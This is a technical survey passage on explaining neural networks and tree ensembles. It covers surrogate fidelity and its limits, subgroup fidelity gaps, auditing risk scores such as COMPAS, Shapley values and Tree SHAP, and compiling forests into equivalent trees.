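A single short tree may be too simple to cover every kind of patient. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the cases into regions that experts recognise, such as patients at different levels of risk, and fits a separate tree in each region.

Penalising the total path length across all regions worked badly because the network could lower the total by making trivial decisions in the easy regions while staying complicated in the hard ones. Penalising only the region with the longest paths fixed this, but training took about nine times as long because two regions alternated as the most complicated. The final version penalises the few most complicated regions together and trains at a normal speed.

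The table shows results on artificial data with five regions, where the training set had only 250 points and some of their labels were wrong.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| On the size of the weights | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all cases | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| A tree for each region, final version | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here the regional penalty improved accuracy because it stopped the network from fitting the wrong labels. It would help less with a network trained on plenty of clean data.

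Over six real datasets, the regional trees agreed with their networks on an average of 89% of cases. A stronger penalty can bring agreement close to 100%, but it makes the network less accurate. With one tree for all cases, a strong penalty on some public datasets made the network predict the same class for everyone. The paper argues that perfect agreement is undesirable because the network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult cases. That makes sense for predictions, but a doctor who relies on the tree to explain the network would be misled in about one case in nine, quite possibly in the difficult cases where an explanation matters most.

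Tree regularization also can't explain a network that is already in use. Retraining with the penalty produces a different network, whose decisions may differ from the old one's. The features still have to be readable, since a short tree of tests on single pixels would mean little to anyone. Wu, Hughes and colleagues left such inputs to future work.

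## What a high fidelity score does and does not show

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a loan network on 95% of held-out applicants. A reader might draw any of four conclusions from this score, but it directly tests only one of them.

| Conclusion | Does the score test it? |
|---|---|
| The surrogate gives the same outputs as the network on similar applicants | Yes, on average over the applicants tested |
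| It gives the same outputs on new kinds of applicants | Only if the analyst measures fidelity on them |
| It relies on the same features | No, because features that vary together can replace each other |
| It carries out the same internal computation | No, because very different computations can have the same output |

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, describes another common assumption, that a surrogate close to the network must also contain most of what makes the network accurate.

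### Close copies that lose the network's advantage

This assumption can fail, as an invented example shows. Four kinds of patient are equally common, and the network's predictions of their yearly medical costs, in thousands of dollars, are exactly right on average.

| Patient | Network | Best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, not obese | 11 | 8 |
| Non-smoker, obese | 11 | 14 |
| Smoker, not obese | 23 | 26 |
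| Smoker, obese | 35 | 32 |

The surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.91 against the network because smoking accounts for most of the variation. But an additive model trained on the true costs would make the same four predictions. The network is more accurate than that model only because it adds 12 for obesity in smokers and nothing in non-smokers. The surrogate leaves out this difference, so someone reading it would conclude that the network adds 6 for obesity in everyone.

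Trees with two levels would fix this copy. A deeper ensemble can have the same problem if the network's advantage comes from a pattern that the ensemble is too small to represent.

Eshbaugh studied this problem for linear surrogates. The paper's "linearity score" is the $R^2$ between the network's outputs and those of the linear model that best fits them. The score describes the network, not the data, because a network can learn a nearly linear function from nonlinear data.

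On each dataset, Eshbaugh compared a linear model trained on the true values, a network, and a linear surrogate of the network. The last three columns give $R^2$ against the true values.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Linear model | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial data follow $y = x\sin x$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric around zero, so no straight line fits it or the network that learned it, and the score is correctly close to zero.

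On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicted the real costs worse than the linear model trained on those costs. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its output that the surrogate doesn't capture.

That conclusion is sound, but the size of the drop is doubtful. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to one large sample, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would have to come from a linear error in the network's own predictions. Correcting that error would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which is implausibly high for medical costs. A small test set or a difference in how the models were fitted probably explains some of the drop. The paper also claims that a close copy did worse than a linear model in several cases, but its tables show only this one.

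The third dataset was California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models only on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them on homes with the lowest and highest incomes as well. Error here means root-mean-square error against the real prices.

| Homes tested | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
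| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was about the same for the middle and highest income groups, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network on the middle group and more accurate on the highest. A fidelity score therefore can't show whether the surrogate or the network predicts better.

Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest group to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour. The formula for $R^2$ may be part of the cause, because it divides by the variation in the network's outputs. If the network gives all the poorest homes similar prices, the same gap between surrogate and network lowers $R^2$ more. Reporting the typical gap in dollars next to $R^2$ would help separate these explanations.

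An analyst can check whether a copy contains the network's advantage by training the same kind of model on the true labels, subtracting its predictions from the network's, and measuring how much of the difference the copy reproduces. In the smokers example, the copy reproduces none of it.

### Groups hidden by an average

An agreement rate of 95% is compatible with perfect agreement on nine tenths of the applicants and 50% agreement on the other tenth:

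$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

With two classes, a coin toss would match the network just as often on that tenth. In general, if the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $d$ of all cases, its disagreement rate in a group that makes up a share $p$ of them can be as high as $d/p$, capped at 100%.

Such gaps can arise even when no one intends to favour a group. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that when one group dominates the data, a single model fits that group at the expense of the others. A surrogate with a limited number of leaves will usually use most of them to fit the majority.

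Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the gap between overall fidelity $F$ and fidelity $F_j$ in the worst-served group:

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

They trained networks on four public datasets and copied each network twice, once with a shallow decision tree and once with an additive model. None of the models received the group as an input. The table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points of agreement on held-out cases.

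| Task | Groups | Additive surrogate | Shallow tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | two sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap was small on three datasets and large on one, the bar-exam data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the large gap, because its standard deviation over five repetitions was only 0.9 points for the additive model and 2.7 for the tree. The bar-exam test set had only about 2,000 students, though, and taking the worst of five groups tends to pick out a small group with a noisy estimate.

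The smallest group didn't always have the lowest fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues also repeated rows from the smaller groups until all groups had equal weight in the tree's training data, but this didn't reliably reduce the gaps in fidelity.

Differences in fidelity between groups matter most when someone uses the surrogate to judge whether the network treats people equally. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the network approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves another 8% of all the women. The two models agree on 96% of applicants, but the gap in approval rates falls from 10 points to 2. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in the gap always equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting extra approvals as positive and extra refusals as negative. If the surrogate also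 refused 8% of all the women whom the network had approved, overall agreement would fall to 92%, but the gap would return to 10 points.

An analyst should report fidelity separately for protected groups, for ranges of the important features, and for applicants near the approval threshold. Each estimate needs enough cases. When agreement is around 90%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a group of 400 and 6 points for a group of 25. If a group is too small, the analyst can run the network on more cases from it. To find other regions with low fidelity, the analyst can grow a small tree that predicts where the two models disagree, then measure fidelity in each leaf on fresh cases.

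### Agreement on new kinds of data

These checks cover only the kinds of cases the analyst already has. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give an example of how agreement can disappear when the data change. In a version about loans, applicants with higher incomes always have higher savings. The network approves people whose savings are above the median, and the surrogate approves people whose income is above the median, so the two models agree on everyone. If a recession then makes income and savings independent, with each equally likely to be above or below its old median, the models agree on only half of the applicants.

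The most direct experiments on this question compared a network with a partly simplified version of it on unfamiliar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the closing brackets in sequences such as "([])". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

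To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues compressed the numbers it uses for this search to as few as four dimensions. On familiar patterns of nesting, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. An analyst who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

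Another simplification made the network use only the bracket it rated highest. This copy was faithful on new patterns but not on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A copy can therefore also make a network seem to generalize better than it does.

The results were similar for larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying one component that helps the network repeat a word from earlier in the program. On such words, agreement was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Fidelity didn't clearly drop on Java programs with deeper nesting, so new data don't always reduce it.

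These copies kept almost all of the original network's weights and still diverged from it. A tree ensemble shares none of those weights, so an analyst has even less reason to assume its fidelity will carry over to new data.

A bank can check whether the surrogate still matches the neural network on new data by running both on last month's applications, or on applications from a region it has just entered, long before it knows who will repay. It can also simulate shifts in the data by changing one feature at a time in real applications.

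Lakkaraju and colleagues build such changes into the surrogate's training. Their method looks for the surrogate $E$ that minimises its worst gap from the teacher $B$:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the gap between the two outputs, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes to a case, limited both in total and per feature. They prove that if the average worst gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then changing one feature within the limit moves the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. A small worst-case gap is therefore evidence that the models respond similarly to individual features, which ordinary fidelity doesn't show.

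They report that these surrogates, which were linear models and sets of rules, kept their fidelity better than those from existing methods when tested on a different group of people, such as patients from another county. They were also at least as faithful on the original data. An analyst with a tree ensemble could approximate the method by adding altered rows to the query points, although large changes would again produce applicants who would never occur in practice.

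### The same outputs for different reasons

If applicants' income and savings rise together, one surrogate can reproduce every decision using only income and another using only savings, so both have perfect fidelity. Querying the network on more applicants of the same kind won't show which feature it uses, although more queries would reduce instability caused by having too few. A forest would probably use both features, because each split considers only a random subset of the features. An importance ranking would then split the importance between them even if the network uses only savings.

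Someone could use a high-fidelity surrogate to make an unacceptable model look acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a set of rules that used race and gender to decide whether defendants were too risky for bail. They then searched for a second set that imitated the first without using race or gender, giving a bonus for each feature that users would expect to see, such as earlier failures to appear in court. This works when the other features together contain most of the information in the excluded ones.

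Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the original model if they saw the imitation than if they saw the model's actual rules. The original model was readable so that the experiment could make this comparison, but the search for an imitation used only the model's outputs. The figure comes from one deliberately misleading explanation, so it doesn't show how often an honest analyst would mislead people by accident.

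A high fidelity score does not show which feature the network uses. An analyst who can query the network can find out by changing savings while holding income fixed, though the altered applicant may be unlike any real one.

A related question is whether forests and networks trained on the same task tend to use the same features. In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes trained both kinds of model separately on the true labels of five real datasets. They then ranked the features for each of 100 cases per dataset, using four methods for forests and two for networks.

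How closely the feature rankings from forests and networks agreed depended on the dataset. On data about fraudulent websites, with only ten columns, the rankings were strongly correlated. On a glaucoma dataset with 66 columns and 170 patients, they were hardly correlated overall, although most methods put the same two features near the top. High accuracy wasn't necessary for agreement, since the models that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, mostly ranked the features alike despite being only about 55% accurate.

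Some of the disagreement came from the ranking methods rather than the models. One network method, sensitivity analysis, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. The other traces the output backwards through the layers. On a diabetic eye disease dataset, sensitivity analysis largely matched the forests, but the tracing method missed two of the three features that all the other methods ranked highest. When two methods disagree about the same network, a difference between a network's ranking and a forest's is weak evidence that the models use different features. In a simulation where no feature mattered, the forests still ranked some features well above others, because a tree has to split on some feature.

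Even perfect agreement on every possible input wouldn't show that two models compute their outputs the same way. One test in a tree can draw the same boundary as 20 hidden units. Comparing the computations requires looking inside the network, as Friedman and colleagues did with the bracket task. Their compressed versions kept track of whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was often enough for familiar sequences. But they lost finer details that the original needed for new sequences.

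### Auditing a risk score

Auditors often have a company's risk scores but no access to the model behind them, so they can't change one feature and see how the score changes. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for this situation, which uses each person's features, risk score and later outcome. None of the four scores studied in the paper is known to come from a neural network, but the method needs only outputs from the model, so it would work the same way for one.

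1. Train a boosted additive model to predict the risk scores.
2. Train another additive model on the same people and features to predict the real outcomes.
3. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the score model's curve. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes justify.
4. Repeat the training on random splits of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference.

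If a score doesn't rise in step with the log odds of the outcome, they first rescale it to make the two curves comparable. They chose additive models because it is easy to subtract one curve from another, while there is no obvious way to do this with random forests.

Two of the scores provided a check on the method. One, a simple formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The surrogate recovered these three numbers and gave the remaining features zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said that it used eight of the 16 features in the data. The surrogate gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex, although they were useful in the outcome model. A surrogate can therefore identify the features a model uses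 when the data include them and no other columns closely duplicate them.

The main audit was of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It used data from the news organisation ProPublica on about 6,000 defendants in Florida. Previous offences had a similar effect on the score and on the outcomes. But the score was low for defendants aged 18 and 19, whose actual risk appeared to be the highest. Compared with the outcomes, the score also overstated the risk for African Americans and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men.

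Tan and colleagues didn't have to decide in advance which features to examine, so their audit could reveal differences nobody had suspected, such as the one for teenagers. It could not establish what caused them, partly because the surrogate copied COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the study, gives the scores' standard deviation as 2.8, so $R^2$ was only about 0.49. A random forest did no better.

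More data would not have helped much, since adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The error is more likely due to information that COMPAS uses but ProPublica's table lacks. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two additive models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues found a small but clear correlation between the two models' errors for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13) and almost none for the other three scores. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't help to predict the outcome.

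Some groups were also small, with only 3% of defendants aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% over 70. For the oldest group, the earlier version of the study found too little evidence of a difference, while the later version found some. As Tan and colleagues point out, the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case a score that matched them perfectly could still be unfair.

Tan and colleagues included race in the surrogate because a model without it can still learn racial differences through correlated features such as income or education. The surrogate's race curve shows that defendants with similar records in the table tend to get different scores depending on their race. This doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, and the score's defenders say it doesn't. Half of the variation in the scores is unexplained, so the cause could be an unrecorded feature that is correlated with race. Only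 the full list of COMPAS's inputs could settle this.

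## How a person can read a tree ensemble

A person can read the additive surrogates from the COMPAS audit one curve at a time, but can't read a deeper ensemble that way. The largest ensemble that Tanna and colleagues allowed has 300 trees of six levels each, with up to 18,900 tests and 19,200 leaves in total. To score one applicant, it follows one path through each tree, which takes up to 1,800 tests, and adds up the 300 leaf values. At one second per test, a person would need up to half an hour for the tests alone.

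### Whether a person could carry out the computation

Zachary Lipton offers one definition of interpretability, that a person could step through a model's computation and reach the same output in a reasonable time. The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that this rules out any program that plays a game better than people do, because a person who could follow its steps would play just as well. The post proposes a different test, in which someone studies the model for a few hours and then has to operate it with a pen and blank paper, without looking at its parameters again. A program that searches through possible moves passes because a person can learn the procedure, but a neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights.

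Commenters replied that a large decision tree fails too, since nobody could remember all its tests. One considers both large trees and neural networks uninterpretable, and expects any accurate tree for a task such as image classification to be large. The post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. Other commenters pointed out that a person could learn the training algorithm and rebuild the network from the data. The author answered that this makes the training transparent but not the trained model. Likewise, someone can learn how boosting works in an hour without learning what the 300 trees in a particular ensemble do.

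The small loan tree, with its three splits, passes both versions of the test. The 300-tree ensemble clearly fails the blank-paper version. On Lipton's version, it does worse than the loan network with 20 hidden units, which takes only 60 multiplications per applicant. The trees still have one advantage over the network in that an auditor can list all the splits on age, for example, and see their thresholds.

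### Questions that are hard for a computer

A person could have a computer read all 378 pages and answer questions about the ensemble. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how much computation the answers take. It considers ensembles that use yes-or-no features and decide by a vote, which may be weighted. The table puts the paper's five questions in terms of an applicant the model rejected.

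| Question | One tree | Many voting trees |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features alone guarantee the refusal, whatever the others are? | fast | coNP-complete |
| How few features are enough to guarantee it? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | fast | NP-complete |
| For what share of the other features' possible values would it stand? | fast | #P-complete |
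| What is each feature's Shapley value? | fast | #P-hard |

"Fast" means the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the model. The other labels refer to classes of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

To answer the first question for one tree, a program discards the leaves that the fixed features rule out and checks whether all the remaining leaves predict refusal. Several trees are harder because the program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, that a single applicant could reach. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations. For 300 such trees, the number of combinations has 542 digits.

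Bassan and colleagues prove that the questions stay hard even if no tree exceeds some small fixed size. But if the number of trees is small and fixed, a program can answer every question in polynomial time except the second, which is hard even for one tree. They therefore advise people who care about interpretability to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

This advice doesn't apply to trees with a single test each. These trees form an additive model, so a program can find the worst value of each feature separately and answer the first three questions quickly, however many trees there are. The results also describe the worst case, and programs that solve logic problems can often handle real ensembles. A surrogate that outputs a probability avoids part of the difficulty because its Shapley values are fast to compute.

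### Adding up contributions along a path

A feature attribution explains a single prediction, not the whole ensemble, by dividing that prediction among the features. A loan officer therefore sees perhaps 20 numbers instead of 300 paths through the trees.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a tree with two splits that predicts the risk of a disease. The tree first tests for fever and, if the patient has one, then tests for a cough. It predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average predicted risk is 20.

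The simplest attribution, which they credit to Saabas, records how the average changes along the path. For a patient with both symptoms:

1. At the top of the tree, the average risk is 20.
2. Among patients with a fever it is 40, so fever gets 20.
3. Among patients with both symptoms it is 80, so cough gets 40.

The contributions and the starting average add up to the prediction (20 + 20 + 40 = 80). For a boosted ensemble, a program adds up each feature's contributions across all the trees.

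Fever and cough play the same role in this tree, yet cough's contribution is twice as large because the tree tests it second. This bias can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough, and so tests for cough first. A patient with only a cough has a risk of 10, one with both symptoms has a risk of 90, and the average risk is 25. Cough matters more in the second tree than in the first, but its contribution falls from 40 to 25.

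| Tree | Path: fever | Path: cough | Shapley: fever | Shapley: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever tested first | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Cough tested first, with 10 added for a cough | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The importance rankings built into many tree programs can have the same fault. A common method scores each feature by the total reduction in squared error from its splits. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, cough's score falls from 3,200 in the first tree to 2,500 in the second, while fever's rises from 1,600 to 3,200.

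### Shapley values

The Shapley values that Kim and colleagues used to score rules also work for features. They remove the dependence on which split comes first by averaging over every order in which someone could learn the features. Let $v(S)$ be the tree's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With $M$ features, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

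where the sum runs over every set $S$ that doesn't contain $i$. In the first tree, the expected output is 20 with nothing known, 40 with either symptom known, and 80 with both. If fever comes first, it adds 20 and cough adds 40. If cough comes first, the amounts are the other way round. Each symptom therefore gets 30. In the second tree, cough gets 35 and fever 30, so cough's value rises along with its effect.

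Lundberg and colleagues told 34 people, recruited online, that fever and cough had together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This suggests that people find this split natural, but the study didn't test whether it helps them predict what the model will do.

A Shapley value could easily mislead the person reading it. A patient whose cough is worth 30 points might think that without it, the risk would drop from 80 to 50, when in fact it would drop to 0. Similarly, an applicant can't tell from a Shapley value for debt how much paying off the debt would help. Rerunning the model with the debt set to zero would show this directly.

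Shapley interaction values give part of the missing information by separating what a feature adds by itself from what it adds together with another. For the first tree, they assign 20 points to fever, 20 to cough, and 20 to having both. But with many features, there are too many pairs to look through for each applicant.

#### Why trees make them quick to compute

For most models, Shapley values take a great deal of computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets and the analyst has to estimate $v(S)$ for each. With a tree, a program can compute $v(S)$ exactly by going down the branches. It follows the applicant's branch at each test on a feature in $S$, and at a test on any other feature it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

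Second, each leaf depends only on the few features tested on its path. The Tree SHAP algorithm therefore goes down the tree once instead of going through the subsets one at a time. At each branch, it tracks what share of the subsets of each size would lead there, because the weights in the formula depend on subset size.

For $T$ trees of depth $D$ with $L$ leaves each, and $M$ features, the direct method takes on the order of $TL2^M$ steps and Tree SHAP takes on the order of $TLD^2$. With 300 six-level trees and 20 features, the direct method takes about 20 billion steps and Tree SHAP about 700,000. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, took 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the number of steps further, to the order of $TLD$.

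Tree SHAP can handle an ensemble one tree at a time, because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values. This doesn't hold when the trees vote, because the last step of a vote compares the total with a threshold. This is why Bassan and colleagues find Shapley values hard to compute for voting trees. Tree SHAP can quickly explain why a surrogate gave an applicant a probability of 0.45, but it can't explain the resulting refusal in the same sense.

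#### Correlated features

Tree SHAP comes in two versions. The path-dependent version weights each branch by the share of training rows that followed it. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from a reference set of real rows. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give different results whenever features are correlated.

The difference can be large. Suppose 45% of patients have both symptoms, 45% have neither, 5% have only a fever, and 5% have only a cough. The first tree's average risk is then 36, which leaves 44 points to divide between the symptoms for a patient who has both. The interventional version gives 22 to each symptom. The path-dependent version gives 38 to fever and 6 to cough. If the tree tested for cough first but gave the same outputs, the path-dependent values would be 6 for fever and 38 for cough.

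Two surrogates with identical outputs can therefore get very different path-dependent values. In a random forest, some trees test fever first and others test cough first, so the differences partly cancel out. Interventional values depend only on the model's outputs, which is a good reason to prefer them for a surrogate, because the order of a surrogate's tests gives no information about the network. Their disadvantage is that they use the model's outputs on unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as a low income with very high savings, where the surrogate may copy the network badly.

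### Replacing the ensemble with one tree or a few rules

Attributions explain one prediction at a time. To describe the whole ensemble, an analyst needs a smaller model. Kim and colleagues made one by discarding rules from a forest, and there are several other ways to make one.

One way to read a tree ensemble is to pick a representative tree. A program measures the distance between every two trees in the forest, for example by comparing which features they split on and at what level, and keeps the tree with the smallest average distance to the others. But the trees in a forest usually grow deep, so the chosen one may have hundreds of splits, some of them on features that don't matter. To avoid this, a program can instead build a new tree, called an artificial representative tree. It adds one split at a time, choosing the split that brings the tree closest to the forest, and stops when further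 splits no longer help.

Another way to read an ensemble is to fit a single tree to its outputs, just as one would to copy a network. If the network is still available, an analyst can usually do better by fitting the tree to it directly, which skips one stage of copying. Each leaf can also hold a small linear model instead of a constant, so the tree needs fewer leaves to follow a slope.

Rule extraction starts from the paths. In a forest of 500 trees, many paths say nearly the same thing with slightly different thresholds, such as "income above 44.8" and "income above 45.1". One method, SIRUS, allows only a few thresholds per feature, so that the same path turns up in many trees. The main steps are:

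1. Grow a forest with these restricted thresholds.
2. Count how many trees contain each path, including the paths that end partway down.
3. Keep the paths above a chosen frequency, and drop any rule that a combination of more frequent rules can reproduce.
4. Give each rule two outputs, the mean for the cases that satisfy it and the mean for those that don't.
5. Fit a non-negative weight to each rule, and add up the weighted outputs and a constant.

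The result might be ten rules with one or two conditions each. These rules may leave out a pattern that matters a great deal to a small group of applicants because it is too rare.

Another rule method, inTrees, removes unnecessary conditions from the forest's own paths and arranges the best rules in a list. The first rule that an applicant satisfies determines the prediction. inTrees chooses rules by how well they predict the true outcomes, so an analyst who uses it to explain a network should replace those outcomes with the network's outputs.

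### Compiling an exactly equivalent tree

All of these reductions change some of the ensemble's decisions. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) instead look for the smallest single tree that makes the same decision as the ensemble on every possible input. The name comes from Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, which were only approximate.

An analyst can always combine an ensemble into a single tree that gives the same predictions, by replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one leaf in every original tree, so the vote there is fixed. Ten trees with three levels and eight leaves each would give a tree with 30 levels and over a billion leaves, most of them redundant or impossible to reach.

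To find a smaller one, Vidal and colleagues collect all the thresholds in the ensemble. These cut the space of inputs into cells, and the ensemble's decision is constant inside each cell. For a box $R$ made of such cells, let $\Phi(R)$ be the smallest depth of a tree that reproduces the ensemble there. It is 0 if every cell in $R$ has the same decision, and otherwise

$$\Phi(R)=1+\min_{\text{splits of }R}\ \max\{\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\}$$

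where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two parts that a split creates. The algorithm applies this rule from the whole space downwards and stores the answer for each box, so that it never solves the same box twice.

With 20 features and nine thresholds on each, there are $10^{20}$ cells and about $6\times10^{34}$ boxes. The algorithm can skip most of the boxes, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

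#### Why no fast method is likely

Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. In terms of loans, a bank has $k$ requirements, each with three alternatives, for example "income above 45, or owns a home, or has no debt". Some requirements may conflict, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any applicant could meet them all.

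We can write each requirement as a tree with three levels that votes "yes" unless all three alternatives fail, and add $k-1$ trees that always vote "no". The ensemble then has $2k-1$ votes, so "yes" wins only if all $k$ requirement trees vote for it. If no applicant can meet every requirement, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf that outputs "no". Otherwise, the tree must output "yes" for some applicant. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and almost nobody expects such a method to exist. For the same reason, even checking whether a proposed tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

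#### How large the trees are

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most three levels each. The table gives the average number of leaves when the algorithm minimises depth.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Equivalent tree | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 13 |
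| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 |

On five of the six datasets, the exact tree has more leaves than the forest it came from. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduces the breast-cancer tree to 890 leaves, but takes 23 minutes instead of 39 seconds.

Most of the leaves cover parts of the space with no training rows. The pruning step removes every split with no training rows on one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training rows, and its accuracy on new cases was almost the same. But it is no longer an exact copy and can differ from the forest on an unusual applicant.

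A faster version of the algorithm still guarantees the same decisions but doesn't try to find the smallest tree. Its trees had about 20% more levels and leaves, and it ran in less than a minute on a dataset with 130,000 rows and 50 features.

These forests were much smaller than most surrogates. The method also preserves only the predicted class, and a tree that reproduced the probabilities too would need a separate leaf wherever the sum of leaf values changes. Some ensembles, such as the earlier one that checks the routes between two bank accounts, have no small equivalent tree.

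### A comparison of twelve methods

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of reducing a forest on 67 real datasets and 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times with a new forest of 500 trees. It limits most of the single-tree methods to leaves with at least 10% of the training rows, so each tree has at most ten leaves.

In a simulation, the researchers know which features matter. One simulation has 100 yes-or-no features. Five of them each add 2 to the outcome, and the other 95 have no effect. In another, the first of ten features determines whether the outcome depends on features 2 to 4 or on features 5 to 7. Other simulations include correlated features, smooth curves, and digits on a seven-segment display with some segments wrong.

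The study measured how closely each small model matched the forest's predictions on new cases and, separately, whether it used the same features. These two measures often favoured different methods. In a simulation where the outcome depended on an exclusive-or rule, RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different features. The most representative tree matched the forest's use of features best in all three classification simulations. It was also very large. In one simulation with a numerical outcome, it had a median of 671 tests and used all 92 irrelevant features.

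SLIM, which fits a linear model in each leaf of a tree, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes. On the 39 datasets with classes, inTrees had the best average rank. The table summarises the recommendations.

| Aim | Numerical outputs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM, or one linear model if it does about as well | inTrees; a single fitted tree is a good alternative |
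| Match the features it uses | most representative tree, or SIRUS | most representative tree, or inTrees |
| Be as small as possible | artificial representative tree | artificial representative tree |

A surrogate that copies a network's probabilities belongs in the column for numerical outputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues also advise comparing several kinds of model on the data at hand, and they advise against treating close predictions alone as an explanation of the forest.

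The recommendations need some care because the study summarises fidelity mostly as ranks, which don't show whether the best method was close to the forest or only better than the others. SLIM also looks smaller than it is, because the study counts its splits but not the coefficients in its leaves. With 20 features, a tree with ten leaves could have 200 coefficients. Only six of the methods could handle classification, so inTrees was compared with fewer alternatives. The inTrees software has also been missing from the main R archive since January 2026.

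Node Harvest, which averages overlapping rules, did well in the simulations. In the simulation with two groups, it used six of the seven relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. But its software failed completely on 15 of the 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes.

For the display digits with irrelevant features added, an ordinary tree trained on the true labels matched the forest's predictions more closely than the other models did, even though it had never been given the forest's outputs. Two models trained on the same data agree to some extent anyway, so an analyst should measure how well such a tree matches the teacher before giving a surrogate credit for its fidelity.

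### Making an ensemble smaller but not more readable

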